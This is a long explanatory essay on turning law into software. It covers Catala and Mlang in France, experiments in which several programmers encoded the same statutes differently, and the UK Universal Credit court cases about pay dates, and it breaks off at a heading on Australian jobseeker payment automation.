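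The team found the mistake because they had worked through the law closely enough to notice what somebody else's program lacked. The test cases had not revealed it, and neither kind of Catala error played a part in the discovery.

Housing benefit was a larger job. *Turning Tax Law into Computer Code* (Merigoux, 2022) reports that 106 pages of law became 7,000 lines of code, which took 50 hours of joint work by lawyers and programmers and another 120 hours of legal research and programming. They found that an executive order gave an amount as 459 euros instead of 59.47 and was missing a table of figures. The government corrected both errors in July 2022. The missing table is a gap that any programmer would run into, but a check for gaps or conflicts would not have caught the wrong amount, because 459 is a valid number.

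*Rules, Computation and Politics. Scrutinizing Unnoticed Programming Choices in French Housing Benefits* looks at the same calculation from the administration's side. The researchers had no access to the official source code, so they rebuilt the calculation and interviewed the civil servants who write the housing rules. They identify three kinds of small, unnoticed choices that programmers make: imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization". They also conclude that errors in published legal texts are a normal part of administrative work.

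The income tax project used a different tool, Mlang. The tax authority's program relied on a custom language from 1990, with later workarounds added by hand. In *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko describe Mlang as a modern replacement that runs the existing rules. They checked it against the authority's private tests and report that the authority was officially moving to it. The tests show that Mlang reproduces the old results, but they don't establish that those results were lawful.

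Catala is still under active development, and the public code repository of CatalaLang, the group behind it, received changes in April 2026. By then the repository had 2,281 stars (a kind of bookmark) and 96 forks (copies that other programmers can modify). These figures measure interest among programmers, but they are not evidence that any agency uses Catala to pay benefits or assess taxes. Replacing an existing system would be a huge task. Merigoux put the software for France's family and social benefits at 6.9 million lines of COBOL, a language from the 1950s.

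### A system that asks for missing facts

A newer design does more than stop when a case stalls. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) uses it to help determine when European police forces may process or share personal data. An official describes the situation on a form, and the system suggests an answer and cites the relevant articles.

The programmers encode each legal rule in two parts. One tests whether the rule applies to the situation, and the other tests whether the situation meets the rule's conditions. Each rule also carries a label: permission, prohibition, obligation, or a right not to act. The system then sorts cases as follows:

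- If no rule applies, it reports that the situation is outside the scope of the regulations it covers.
- If the rules whose conditions are met agree, it gives their answer.
- If those rules contradict each other, it shows the conflict and asks the official which should prevail. It stores the reply as a temporary rule and passes it to an expert for approval.
- If some rules apply but the situation meets the conditions of none, it looks for missing facts.

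Bouche-Pillon and colleagues expect most contradictions to come from encoding mistakes or forgotten exceptions, not from the law itself. Sending these cases to an expert makes sense. The reason for letting the official choose first is less clear, since an official who wants the data may not be the best judge of which rule should override the other.

Article 10 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive shows how the search for missing facts works. It allows the police to process sensitive data, such as health records, only if this is strictly necessary and there are safeguards for the person's rights. The processing must also be authorised by law, protect someone's vital interests, or involve data the person has made public. The system arranges these conditions in a decision tree and checks them in turn. A simple version stops at the first failure, so the official might confirm that the processing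 is necessary, run the system again and only then learn that it also needs a legal basis. The improved version sets aside each unmet condition, along with any that depend on it, and continues to the end, so it can list all the missing facts at once.

The same article shows how this step can fail. It allows processing of sensitive data "only where" its conditions hold, so the researchers add an unwritten rule that prohibits processing unless the permission applies. If an official forgets to enter that the processing is necessary, the situation satisfies the prohibition but not the permission under the rules as printed. The system then has a consistent answer, so it would return "prohibited" without prompting the official about necessity.

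Bouche-Pillon and colleagues report no error rates and no trial with police officers. They worked through this one use case, describe their tests as "limited to proof-of-concepts", and plan a larger benchmark with real data. No one yet knows whether the questions would help an official reach a correct decision.

### Formal verification and open texture

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program has a particular property. Merigoux and colleagues proved that translating Catala's defaults into ordinary code does not change the results. The proof took a month and does not cover every feature of the language. It protects the heating grant against errors in that translation, but not against a misreading of the statute, which would be translated just as accurately.

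Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, propose that a language model translate statutes and precedents into an extended version of Catala and that a separate checker accept or reject the result. The checker could test in advance whether every possible input leads to a defined result and whether any rules conflict, which would reveal the tenant's problem before she applied.

The checker could prove much less about open-textured terms. In a deadline or tax calculation, it could prove that the answer follows from the encoded rules. If the law requires something to be reasonable or proportionate, it could confirm only that the argument covers every required step and that each step follows from the last. People could still dispute the premises. For the woman whose grandson sleeps on her sofa, the checker could confirm that someone had addressed whether she lives alone, but not that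 their answer was right.

Heydari and Leowald treat a conflict error as a sign of ambiguity that calls for judgement. This works for ambiguity between two rules, but not for a vague phrase inside one rule, such as "lives alone", because no second rule contradicts it.

They also expect open texture to shrink over time, drawing on the philosopher John Horty's account of precedent, in which each ruling settles more of how competing considerations rank. Suppose a court bans mopeds from a park because their speed endangers pedestrians, even though people ride them for fun. The court has ranked danger above recreation, so a later court must also ban a fast motorised scooter, while a child's tricycle may enter. An ambulance raises a consideration that no court has weighed, so a judge could decide either way.

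This seems plausible for questions that people often litigate. It is less convincing for a 300-euro grant, where few applicants would go to court. It also assumes that judges rank considerations faster than new ones arise.

### Missing fields and wrong readings

These checks all compare the encoded rules with one another or with the facts on the form. The widow's injury compensation appears in neither the rules nor the form, so rewriting the heating program in Catala would not help her.

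The best defence against overlooked situations is a person who knows the kinds of lives the rules have to cover. Merigoux gives the example of a programmer who assumes that every child belongs to one household until a lawyer asks about parents who share custody. They can then add a field for shared custody and look for the rule that governs it. This works only for situations that one of them thinks of.

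A program can also follow a wrong reading of the law exactly. If "67 or over" means 67 by the end of the winter, a heating program that checks age as of today is wrong, but there is no gap or conflict to report because the program still has a date, a rule and a result.

COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, quotes the Catala team's aim of "semantic equivalence with the law itself". This aim is hard to reconcile with Merigoux's account, in which a program fixes one interpretation before any court has ruled. He compares the person subject to the program's decision to a defendant who may argue only from the prosecutor's reading of the law. Merigoux suggests a special court that would rule on imaginary cases while programmers are still writing the software. Later judgments in real cases would take precedence.

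Until such a court exists, catching a misreading of the law depends on lawyers reading the code. Merigoux and colleagues tested this with 18 French law students who had never programmed. They gave the students part of the section 121 code with a deliberate mistake, a "less than or equal" sign replaced by "greater than or equal". After a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required, but five of those seven had missed the mistake. The designers found this very encouraging after a two-hour introduction. The students were also unfamiliar with American tax law.

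## Experiments in which programmers turned the same law into code

The law students who missed the reversed sign in the Catala test were checking someone else's code. In each of three other experiments, researchers gave several people the same legal text and compared the programs they wrote. Where two programs treated the same case differently, the programmers had misread the text or made a choice it left open, often without noticing.

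### Speeding tickets for a single commute

Speeding laws look easy to automate. *Strict-ish liability*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, points out that speeding is a strict liability offence, which means a driver can be guilty without knowing or intending it. A program should therefore only have to compare the car's speed with the limit. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues tested this idea in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, presented at a Stanford conference in April 2013.

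The researchers recruited 52 programmers. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), these were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy. Each student had two weeks to write a program that counted speeding violations and issued mock tickets, without conferring with the others. The speeds came from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius on an hour-long commute, and realistic speed limits came from a hand-built dataset. One group had to follow the letter of the law and another its intent. A third worked from a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked, and the researchers also explained it aloud.

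The programmers all had exact speeds and limits, yet their programs issued different numbers of tickets. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports the researchers' explanation that the programmers had to make assumptions, such as whether to punish every violation or overlook small ones. Some students, particularly in the letter-of-the-law group, found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. Most officers let drivers exceed the limit by 5 to 10 miles an hour.

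An officer with a speed gun gets an occasional reading, while a car's computer can produce a continuous stream. The students therefore also had to decide whether each reading above the limit was a separate offence or a whole run of them counted as one, and whether a long offence was worse than a short one.

Programs that apply the same speed limit to the same drive can issue very different numbers of tickets. In an invented example, a car reports its speed once a second, and its driver does 58 miles an hour in a 55 zone for four minutes, except for one second halfway through when she drops to 55. A program that tickets every reading over the limit issues 239 tickets. One that tickets every unbroken run of such readings issues two, because the slow second splits the offence. One that allows a tolerance of 5 miles an hour issues none.

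The researchers then asked the students whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All but one said no, and the other said yes only if she could build in a secret exception for herself.

Their answer makes sense if the limit was never meant to be fully enforced. In a later article, *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue that legislators made many such laws assuming, without saying so, that the police would be lenient. They also describe red-light cameras that allow drivers a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, which required someone to express leniency as a number. A ticket for driving 58 in a 55 zone is lawful under the wording of the limit, but whether it counts as a boundary failure depends on how much weight one gives to how officers have always applied the limit.

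Shay, Hartzog and colleagues concluded that someone with authority to set rules should make these decisions, and warned against leaving them to outside contractors. They thought a careful specification and rigorous testing would reduce the variation. That seems right, but if the specification is wrong, every program that follows it will be wrong in the same way. If its author chose one ticket per reading, for example, every program would issue 239 tickets.

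### Three coders and the Copyright Act

People who encode statutes long regarded the work as largely literal translation, but *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) describes a shift towards treating it as interpretation. An Australian experiment illustrates how far interpretations can differ, even among colleagues.

In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) asked three legally trained research assistants to translate parts of the Australian Copyright Act 1968 into Turnip, a programming language for legal rules. The three had already worked together on a larger encoding project. In the first week they separately encoded four exceptions to copyright, for research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. In the second week they encoded three other sections, on what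 copyright is and how people infringe it. They had up to seven and a half hours each week.

A Turnip program consists of *atoms*, which are statements that can be true or false, and rules that connect them. The second week began with a two-hour meeting at which the coders wrote a shared list of key atoms. They then went back to working alone. Witt and colleagues measured the overlap between each pair of coders by dividing the number of items they shared by the average number each had written. They measured it again after tidying up the files, for example by making tenses consistent and removing words such as "the". The average overlap, rounded, was:

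| | Week 1, no shared list | Week 2, shared list |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms as submitted | 4% | 58% |
| Atoms after tidying | 40% | 85% |
| Rules as submitted | 0% | 1% |
| Rules after tidying | 17% | 39% |

Tidying alone raised the first week's overlap in atoms from 4% to 40%, so much of the initial disagreement was only about names. The jump in the second week is less impressive than it looks, because the coders had just written a common list of terms and would naturally use it. The sections also differed between the weeks, which may explain some of the change. Witt and colleagues caution that three coders are too few to generalise from.

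The rules matter more because they determine the outcome, and the coders shared only 39% of them even after the meeting and the tidying. But this figure probably overstates the legal disagreement, because "If A or B, then C" can be written as one rule or two with the same results. To find out how often the three programs would decide a case differently, somebody would have to run them all on the same cases.

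Some of the differences were clearly about the law. One coder represented the exception for "research or study" as a single atom, while another used eight, separating research from study and teaching from lecturing. Witt and colleagues think the single atom risks departing from the law, because an Australian court considered research and study separately in a 1990 case.

The same section lists five matters that a decision-maker "shall" have regard to when judging whether a use is fair. Two coders wrote these as obligations, while the third wrote them as ordinary statements, which removes the duty to consider them. In the rules Witt and colleagues print, only one coder includes the fifth matter, how much of the work someone copied. The other two may have put it in a separate rule. If they left it out, their programs would treat a photocopied page and a photocopied book alike on this point.

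Another section lists three matters a court must consider, but the word "include" leaves the list open. A program that contains only those three closes the list, a mistake much like the closed-world assumption in the British Nationality Act program. The coders mostly flagged open lists and vague terms for a person to interpret. Witt and colleagues admit they would like a more robust method than an asterisk in a description.

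They also insist that consistent code can still be legally wrong, so they check it separately against the statute's context and purpose and against court decisions. Merigoux proposes a special court that would settle doubtful readings in advance. Australian courts could not do this, because the constitution lets them hear a matter only when it involves an immediate right, duty or liability.

### Fifteen teams and one bankruptcy rule

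The copyright coders all had legal training. Many people who write legal software have none, and the usual advice is to pair them with a lawyer. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested that advice at a large American university. Nine of their fifteen teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Each team had up to five hours, including a warm-up exercise, to build a web tool that asks a debtor questions and predicts whether part of the US Bankruptcy Code applies.

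Bankruptcy cancels many debts, but the chosen excerpt protects three kinds from cancellation: debts from fraud, child support or alimony, and student loans. A court can still cancel student loans if repayment would cause "undue hardship" to the debtor and any dependents. Courts agree that if someone has several kinds of debt, each needs separate assessment.

Only two of the fifteen tools handled all three kinds of debt correctly, one from each type of team, although this part was supposed to be easy. One computer scientist remarked, "Maybe I'm missing something, but this seems very simple". Some tools stopped asking questions once a user reported child support, so a father who also had a student loan would never learn that he might get relief on the loan. Several teams thought that a fraudster could escape his debts by enrolling in school. One pair noticed that this "doesn't seem right" but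 decided that it was what the text said.

A debtor with two kinds of debt is not unusual, but he fell outside the programmed scope of these tools because the programmers had misunderstood how the law's paragraphs fit together. The tools still gave him advice that looked normal.

The law students generally understood the provision, but the code did not fully reflect what they knew. Most of them wrote an outline or drew a flowchart for their programming partner, and these often failed to cover people with several debts. When one law student saw the tool jump to the wrong question, the programmer said that any problem must be in the outline, and the team changed nothing. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing.

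None of the nine computer science teams recognised "undue hardship" as legally ambiguous. Six repeated the phrase to users and left them to decide what it meant, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one omitted hardship, so its tool treated every student loan as impossible to discharge.

All six law students saw the ambiguity, but five of their teams resolved it by making the test stricter than the one courts apply, because sharp limits are easier to program. Many replaced a "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people with incomes above it. Another tool asked whether the user would be unable to afford food, water or basic necessities, although judges have also allowed debtors things such as a television or a pet. The sixth team's tool instead told users with student loans to see a lawyer.

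None of the participants recognised the errors in their tools. Sixteen of the 19 computer scientists were willing to put their tool on a public advice website, and 15 would have let court clerks use it to decide cases. Four of the six law students were also willing to put theirs on the website, but none would have let clerks use it to decide cases, because they thought the law had too many nuances.

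There were too few teams for the difference between one correct tool in six and one in nine to show whether a lawyer helps. The results do show that a team with a lawyer can still produce an incorrect tool. The conditions resembled a weekend programming contest more than a software company, and Escher and colleagues caution against applying the results to large projects with long timelines and experienced staff.

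### Second versions, unusual cases and published assumptions

In *double encoding*, two people or teams encode the same provision separately and compare the results. Ideally they run both programs on the same cases and send every difference to a lawyer. None of the three experiments tested this as a safeguard, but some evidence supports it indirectly. In the bankruptcy study, computer scientists who divided the legal research between them accepted each other's answers, while those who worked through it together argued. In one pair, a programmer thought a "debtor" was someone to whom money is owed, until the other produced a different definition. The only computer science team to build a correct tool did so through an argument of this kind. The nearest example from real software is the French family benefits project, in which the Catala team found that OpenFisca was missing a rule after encoding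 the same law themselves.

The method depends on the two versions being independent. Two computer science teams could easily have agreed that "undue hardship" needed no interpretation, so it helps if the people writing the versions have different training. A meeting like the one in the copyright experiment should probably take place after both versions are written, because agreeing on terms beforehand may hide the disagreements that a second version is meant to reveal. The same problem would arise with language models, which Heydari and Leowald propose using to translate statutes. A model could produce a second version quickly, but it might well repeat its own misreading.

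There is better evidence for testing unusual cases. Every bankruptcy team tested its own tool, yet 13 of them still finished with a faulty one. Escher and colleagues exposed the faults by running invented debtors with different mixtures of debts through each tool. Three kinds of debt give only seven possible combinations, few enough for anyone to check in an afternoon. It seems to matter that someone other than the programmer did this testing, because programmers tend to try the cases they had in mind when writing the code. One programmer who hit an error changed the inputs slightly, saw that the error had gone away and declared the tool fixed. Such tests need a known right answer, so they work for the father with two debts but not for a borderline case of hardship. Past court decisions can supply some answers, and Witt and colleagues made a start on testing their encodings against them.

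A designer can also publish the assumptions behind a program. Mowbray, Chung and Greenleaf (2023), in *Applying the Rule of Law in Automated Decision Systems*, recommended this to the inquiry into Robodebt, an Australian scheme that raised hundreds of thousands of wrong welfare debts. They want agencies to publish the code of every government system, with a statement of the statutes, manuals and readings of case law that it implements. They also want the code to follow the statute as closely as possible, section by section. This can be consistent with the doubts about literal translation, because code can follow the order of a statute and still depend on a choice about what "research or study" means.

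The proposal would at least bring some hidden choices into the open. Robohub reports that Harry Surden, who moderated the session at the 2013 conference, observed that the tax program TurboTax contains many judgements that the US tax authority accepts more or less without question. But Mowbray and colleagues offer their recommendations without a trial, and they also develop a system that follows them. Programmers can list only the assumptions they know they have made, and the teams whose tools stopped at the first debt would not have listed that assumption. Readers of the published code might find it, though the Catala test suggests that they could easily miss it too.

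## Universal Credit and the pay dates its software did not expect

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for people on low incomes, in or out of work. Its software uses payroll data to calculate each monthly payment. The benefit's designers seem to have assumed, without noticing, that a monthly salary would arrive once in every month the software assesses. But many employers pay early when payday falls on a weekend or bank holiday, so some claimants appeared to earn double in one month and nothing in the next. Four single mothers took the government to court over this and won in the Court of Appeal (*Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors*, 2020). The software had followed its regulations correctly, unlike the heating program that refused the widow.

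### How an early payday costs money

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) looks at a claimant's circumstances over an *assessment period* of one month, counted from the date of her claim. The software adds up her maximum award, which includes amounts for living costs, children and rent, then deducts part of her earnings. Employers report each salary payment to the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), which passes the figures to the DWP. Regulation 54 of the Universal Credit Regulations 2013 bases earned income on "the actual amounts received in that period". If no figures arrive for a period, her earnings from that job count as nil.

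Danielle Johnson, one of the four, was a school dinner lady who earned £472 a month. She claimed on 31 August 2017, so her assessment periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-to-last day of the next. The school paid her on the last working day of the month. For someone with these dates, spring 2018 went as follows:

- 28 February to 30 March: two salaries. February's arrived on 28 February. March ended on a Saturday and the day before was Good Friday, so March's salary arrived on Thursday 29 March.
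- 31 March to 29 April: no salary, because April's arrived on Monday 30 April.

Over the whole of 2018, such a claimant had three periods with two salaries and four with none.

This might seem to even out, but the claimants lost money because of the *work allowance*, the amount that people with children or a limited ability to work can earn before their benefit falls. In 2020 it was £292 a month for those whose award included housing costs. Above that, the DWP deducted 63% of net pay from the award, a rate known as the taper. Both rates have changed since. For a single parent who took home £1,000 a month, the deductions were:

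| | Pay counted | Pay above the allowance | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One normal month | £1,000 | £708 | £446.04 |
| Two normal months | £2,000 | £1,416 | £892.08 |
| Month with two salaries | £2,000 | £1,708 | £1,076.04 |
| Month with no salary | £0 | £0 | £0 |

She earns £2,000 over the two months either way, but the early payday costs her £183.96, which is 63% of one £292 allowance. She cannot use the allowance in the month without pay or carry it over. The £183.96 figure applies if her maximum award is at least £1,076.04 a month. With a smaller award, the deduction would stop when the award reached zero, and she would lose less.

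The legal scholar Jed Meers, in *Fatally upsetting the computer*, puts the loss from four such shifts in a year at £1,168. That is the total of four allowances, but losing £1 of allowance reduces the benefit by only 63p, so the cash loss is £735.84. In 2018, when the allowance was £192, four shifts cost £483.84, close to the £500 a year that Ms Johnson told the court she was losing.

The payments also varied widely. Claire Woods, another of the four, received £64.91 for a period with two salaries, £913.76 for one with a single salary and £1,281.19 for one with none. She went to food banks and turned down a promotion, because receiving the higher salary twice in one period would have left her with no benefit. She wanted to become an occupational therapist, but the National Health Service pays its staff on the last working day of the month, so she worked for a livestock auction and a café instead.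 Her sister also claimed Universal Credit but did not have this problem, because her assessment periods began on the 15th.

The software did not flag these failures. The women received ordinary awards, and job centre staff had not warned them that the date of a claim could matter. Ms Woods closed her claim to start another with better dates, but a rule tied the new claim to the old dates. She would have had to go without benefits for more than six months to get new ones.

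HMRC's guidance was that employers who paid early should report the contractual payday instead of the actual one. Following this would have helped people whose contracts named the last day of the month, though perhaps not those, like Ms Johnson, whose payday was the last *working* day. A DWP official appeared to assume in evidence that employers followed the guidance.

### An attempt to solve it by interpretation

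In January 2019, two judges sitting as the Divisional Court found for the women on a reading of regulation 54 that the judges had raised themselves and none of the claimants had argued. The regulation says that earnings "in respect of" a period are to be "based on" the amounts received, not that they equal those amounts. The judges took this to mean that the DWP must adjust the figure when a payment clearly belongs to another month. On this view, the regulations were sound and the DWP had misapplied them.

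The Court of Appeal rejected that reading in June 2020. Lady Justice Rose, who gave the main judgment, pointed out that regulation 54 covers every kind of work. A tradesman may take a deposit before a job and a lump sum months later, and a salesperson may receive a bonus for half a year's sales. If the DWP had to decide which period each payment belonged to, officials would have to judge a great many cases individually, but the scheme depended on a computer doing the calculation. Rose explained "based on" more simply, as reflecting the fact that other regulations adjust the amount received, for example by leaving out certain expenses.

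The rules also gave officials no exception that applied. Regulation 61 lets them set aside payroll data that are late or wrong, but these employers had reported accurately and on time.

At this stage, automation helped the DWP, because Rose treated it as evidence of what the regulation meant. That seems reasonable for a rule written with a computer in mind. But the more closely a department fits a rule to its software, the less room judges have to interpret the rule in favour of someone the software handles badly.

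### Irrationality

The claimants originally argued that the rules were irrational. Irrationality, also called Wednesbury unreasonableness after a 1948 case, is a ground of judicial review that allows a court to examine the substance of a decision. Under the traditional test, a decision is irrational if it is so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it or, more simply, if it is outside the range of reasonable decisions. Faulty reasoning can also make a decision irrational, but *Johnson* was mainly about the result. The women were challenging the DWP's failure to add an exception to the regulations, so they did not have to show that an official had unlawfully failed to exercise discretion.

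Rose adapted her approach from a 2018 case about legal aid fees and asked four questions:

1. What are the disadvantages of leaving the problem unsolved?
2. What are the disadvantages of solving it?
3. Would a solution fit the nature of Universal Credit?
4. Could a reasonable minister have struck the balance this way?

The parties hardly disputed the first question. The court heard that the problem might affect about 85,000 claimants. Universal Credit is supposed to encourage work, yet the women said their finances would be easier to manage without a job. The DWP accepted that the effect on them was arbitrary and did not claim it served any policy, so it argued that a solution would have disadvantages.

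The DWP first argued that assessment periods were never meant to match calendar months, and that the women's employers paid them "irregularly". Rose replied that the DWP had chosen monthly periods because about 75% of workers are paid monthly. By the DWP's standard, everyone on a monthly salary would be paid irregularly, since any payday can fall on a weekend.

The DWP also argued that a scheme for millions of people needs *bright lines*, simple limits that some people will always narrowly miss. Rose accepted this for a limit such as the minimum age of 18, but not for a predictable loss that recurred several times a year and depended on the day someone had applied. Besides, the regulations already contained detailed exceptions. One exempted compensation paid to victims of the 2017 Manchester bombing, and another, added in 2018, created a short assessment period to spare the DWP some complicated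 administration.

### The cost of reprogramming as a defence

The DWP's remaining argument was that its software could not handle an exception. By September 2018 the system had cost £1.3 billion, and the DWP expected to spend another £1 billion to finish it. Neil Couling, the official responsible for the programme, said that a calculator able to change assessment periods would require a complete rebuild and cost at least many hundreds of millions of pounds. His colleague Debbie McMahon also spoke of rebuilding the calculator from scratch, but her lowest estimate was about £7.35 million, not counting savings lost through delay. Alternatively, staff could correct cases by hand, but each correction would take about an hour and a half, carry a higher risk of error and work only while the claimant stayed in the same job.

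The two estimates are so far apart that it is hard to know what the DWP had priced. Spread over 85,000 people, £7.35 million is about £86 each, less than half of what a single early payday cost the parent on £1,000 a month. Manual correction looks much less practical, since going through 85,000 cases just once would take 127,500 hours. Rose did not make these comparisons or suggest how much a fix would have to cost before refusing to act became reasonable. She also did not accept that the DWP needed to rebuild anything.

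Rose described a much smaller change. The software would first check whether a claimant's payday coincided with the end of her assessment period. If that payday fell on a weekend or bank holiday and two roughly equal payments arrived in the same period, it would move the second payment to the next period. The DWP could know all the relevant dates in advance, including Easter. She accepted that the change might not solve every case.

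The DWP warned that a solution that looked sensible in court might have a hidden defect. This was a fair point, because nobody had tested Rose's rule and judges do not know the code. But the argument was weakened by the department's repeated amendments to the regulations, which it had made, as Rose put it, "without fatally upsetting the computer".

Documents from the design stage were also unhelpful to the DWP. In January 2012 the minister wanted to let people paid monthly choose an assessment period that matched their payday. This would probably have avoided the problem, but the DWP dropped the idea after further work. The minister also worried that claimants might manipulate the system by taking large bonuses and low salaries. Officials told him they were working on thresholds that would prompt someone to investigate large changes in earnings. These thresholds would have been a form of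 abstention and might well have caught the doubled salaries, but they never became part of the scheme.

The Court of Appeal held that no reasonable minister would have refused to solve such a specific problem. It formally declared that the calculation method was irrational and unlawful for people in the women's situation, and left the DWP to design the solution. Lord Justice Underhill, who agreed with Rose, added that the case depended on its own circumstances and did not affect the lawfulness of Universal Credit in general. The DWP did not appeal.

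### Four-weekly pay and the benefit cap

Sharon Pantellerisco's case showed how narrow the ruling was. She worked 16 hours a week as a paid carer at the minimum rate of £8.21 an hour, and her employer paid her every four weeks. A year has 13 four-week pay cycles but only 12 assessment periods, so she received one payment in eleven of the periods and two in the other.

This mattered because of the *benefit cap*, which limited her household's benefits to £1,666.67 a month. To encourage work, the regulations lift the cap in any period in which a claimant's earnings reach a threshold. They set the threshold at the pay for 16 hours a week at the minimum rate, converted to a monthly amount. She worked exactly those hours, but the figures did not match:

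- Threshold: 16 × £8.21 × 52 ÷ 12 = £569.23
- Four weeks' pay: 16 × £8.21 × 4 = £525.44

Ms Pantellerisco was £43.79 short in eleven periods out of twelve. According to the High Court's judgment in *Pantellerisco v SSWP* (2020), she received £1,398.87 instead of £1,862.10 for one period in the summer of 2019, a difference of £463.23.

Mr Justice Garnham ruled in her favour in July 2020, four weeks after *Johnson*, using Rose's questions. He gave heavy weight to the fact that the form on which employers report pay to HMRC has a box for pay frequency, though the DWP did not use that information to calculate awards. Since the information existed, he thought most of the practical difficulty had disappeared. He considered her case even stronger than Ms Johnson's, because four-weekly pay is completely regular and the problem arose in eleven months of the year instead of a few.

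The Court of Appeal's *Pantellerisco & Ors v The Secretary of State for Work And Pensions* (2021) reversed his decision. Underhill, who gave the judgment, considered the similarity to *Johnson* superficial. He distinguished the cases as follows:

| | *Johnson* | *Pantellerisco* |
|---|---|---|
| Pay cycle | Monthly, like the assessment period | Every four weeks |
| Cause of the problem | Banking days push a salary into the wrong period | The pay cycle does not match the assessment period |
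| What the claimant loses | An allowance that the regulations clearly meant her to have | An exemption that the regulations deliberately tie to pay received in a calendar month |
| What a solution has to do | Count a payment on the day it was due | Count wages that she has earned but not yet received |
| Change to the software | Depends only on predictable dates | Almost certainly much harder |

The decisive difference was that Ms Johnson needed the DWP to treat a real payment as arriving a day or two later, while Ms Pantellerisco needed it to treat money as received when her employer had not paid it. Carol Krahé, the official responsible for policy on the cap, had told the court that calculations must rest on actual data, not predictions, and that any reform had to allow for changing pay patterns and people with several jobs. Underhill thought Garnham had misunderstood this evidence. The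 box on the form would show that a claimant had probably earned more than she had received, but not how to count the extra money reliably.

Underhill also considered two other ways to change the rule. He thought it would be incoherent to use one period for the threshold and another for the rest of the calculation. When the judges asked Ms Pantellerisco's barrister for a solution, he proposed going back to counting hours worked, as an earlier benefit had done. That would have overturned a deliberate policy. Courts are especially cautious about overturning policy when it concerns welfare and when, as here, both Houses of Parliament have approved the regulations.

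Claimants could in principle avoid the problem by working an hour or two more each week or by changing jobs. Ms Pantellerisco could not easily work more because her grandmother's care plan fixed her hours, and her employer said it could not pay monthly because the local authority paid it every four weeks. She eventually found another employer who paid monthly.

The legal distinction is clear, but it has little to do with how much people lost. Losing £463.23 in each of eleven capped months adds up to more than £5,000, about seven times what four early paydays cost the parent on £1,000 a month. Nobody could say how many people were in Ms Pantellerisco's position, although Underhill accepted that the number must be substantial.

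He also decided the case on thin evidence. He acknowledged that the DWP had not explained its concerns in any detail and that nobody had proposed a specific solution. The Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), the charity that brought the case, had earlier recommended to a parliamentary committee that the DWP average people's earnings, which officials already did by hand when deciding whether someone had to look for more work. Ms Pantellerisco's lawyers did not develop the idea in court. In *Johnson*, Rose could describe a workable rule in a few sentences, and a similarly concrete proposal might have made this case closer. CPAG's *Universal credit, benefit cap and those paid 4 weekly* records that Ms Pantellerisco applied for permission to appeal to the Supreme Court.

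### Past awards

The DWP changed regulation 61 for people with monthly salaries, with effect from 16 November 2020. The change did not apply to assessment periods that had begun before that date, so it did not help people who had already lost money.

One of them was a hospital records assistant, the claimant in the Upper Tribunal's *JN v SSWP (UC)* (2023). She claimed Universal Credit on 28 January 2020. Her employer paid her on the last Wednesday of each month, so the date of her payday varied even when no banks were closed, but the DWP accepted that her case matched Ms Johnson's in every way that mattered. Four times that year, the DWP decided that she was entitled to nothing. A lower tribunal upheld all four decisions in August 2021, more than a year after *Johnson*, because the old regulations had still been in force for those periods.

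The DWP defended that result by arguing that the declaration in *Johnson* had no legal effect on awards for the time before the regulations changed. Judge Wright disagreed, because ministers have to comply with a declaration even though it does not order them to do anything. It was harder to decide when this declaration took effect. He concluded that the judges in *Johnson* had condemned the failure to correct the regulations once the problem became apparent, not the regulations as first made in 2013. The problem was apparent by April 2018 at the latest, when Ms Johnson and Ms Woods began their cases, so all four decisions against the records assistant were unlawful.

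But he could not calculate the right award himself, because the new regulations did not cover those periods and deleting words from the old ones would not have produced a rule that helped her. He sent the decisions back to the DWP, which had to make them again without using the old method.

Judge Wright noted that, after the Divisional Court's ruling, the DWP had apparently corrected at least some of Ms Johnson's awards with a manual adjustment that overrode the computer. Another workaround, mentioned in evidence in *Johnson*, stopped the benefit cap from applying to some people in months when they seemed to have no salary. The DWP could therefore override the computer in individual cases, even if it was right that it could not do so for everybody.

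### How far the computer shaped the argument

Writing soon after *Johnson*, Meers describes the DWP's case as close to "computer says no". He criticises the department for being willing to let some 85,000 people suffer solely to keep its computer system coherent. He also regards the ruling as a rare success for an irrationality claim in social security. In *Caine*, also decided in 2020, the claimant could not show that the formula for housing costs was irrational, even though it did not reflect a full year's rent. Meers concludes that administrative law can still reach automated systems in the most egregious cases.

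*Pantellerisco* supports his caution. But the software's needs did not decide every issue. In *Johnson*, they supported the DWP's reading of regulation 54 but were not enough to defeat the irrationality challenge. In *Pantellerisco*, Underhill thought the main difficulty was counting money that had not arrived, which would also be a problem if a clerk did the calculation by hand. He had already said in *Johnson* that benefit schemes may need bright lines even without computers.

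Meers also writes of "subservience to a computerized black box". That description is not quite accurate, because the regulations are public and anyone with a payslip and a calendar can work out the £183.96.

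## Australian jobseeker payments: the law changed and the software did not

The software behind Universal Credit applied its regulations correctly, so the claimants had to persuade judges that the regulations themselves were irrational. In Australia, nobody updated the software when Parliament changed the law. An April 2022 amendment replaced "must" with "may" in a social security statute, which allowed officials to decide against cancelling an unemployed person's payment, but a computer system kept cancelling payments automatically for almost 27 months. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, an investigation published in August 2025, reconstructs how this happened.

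### How a missed appointment leads to a cancelled payment

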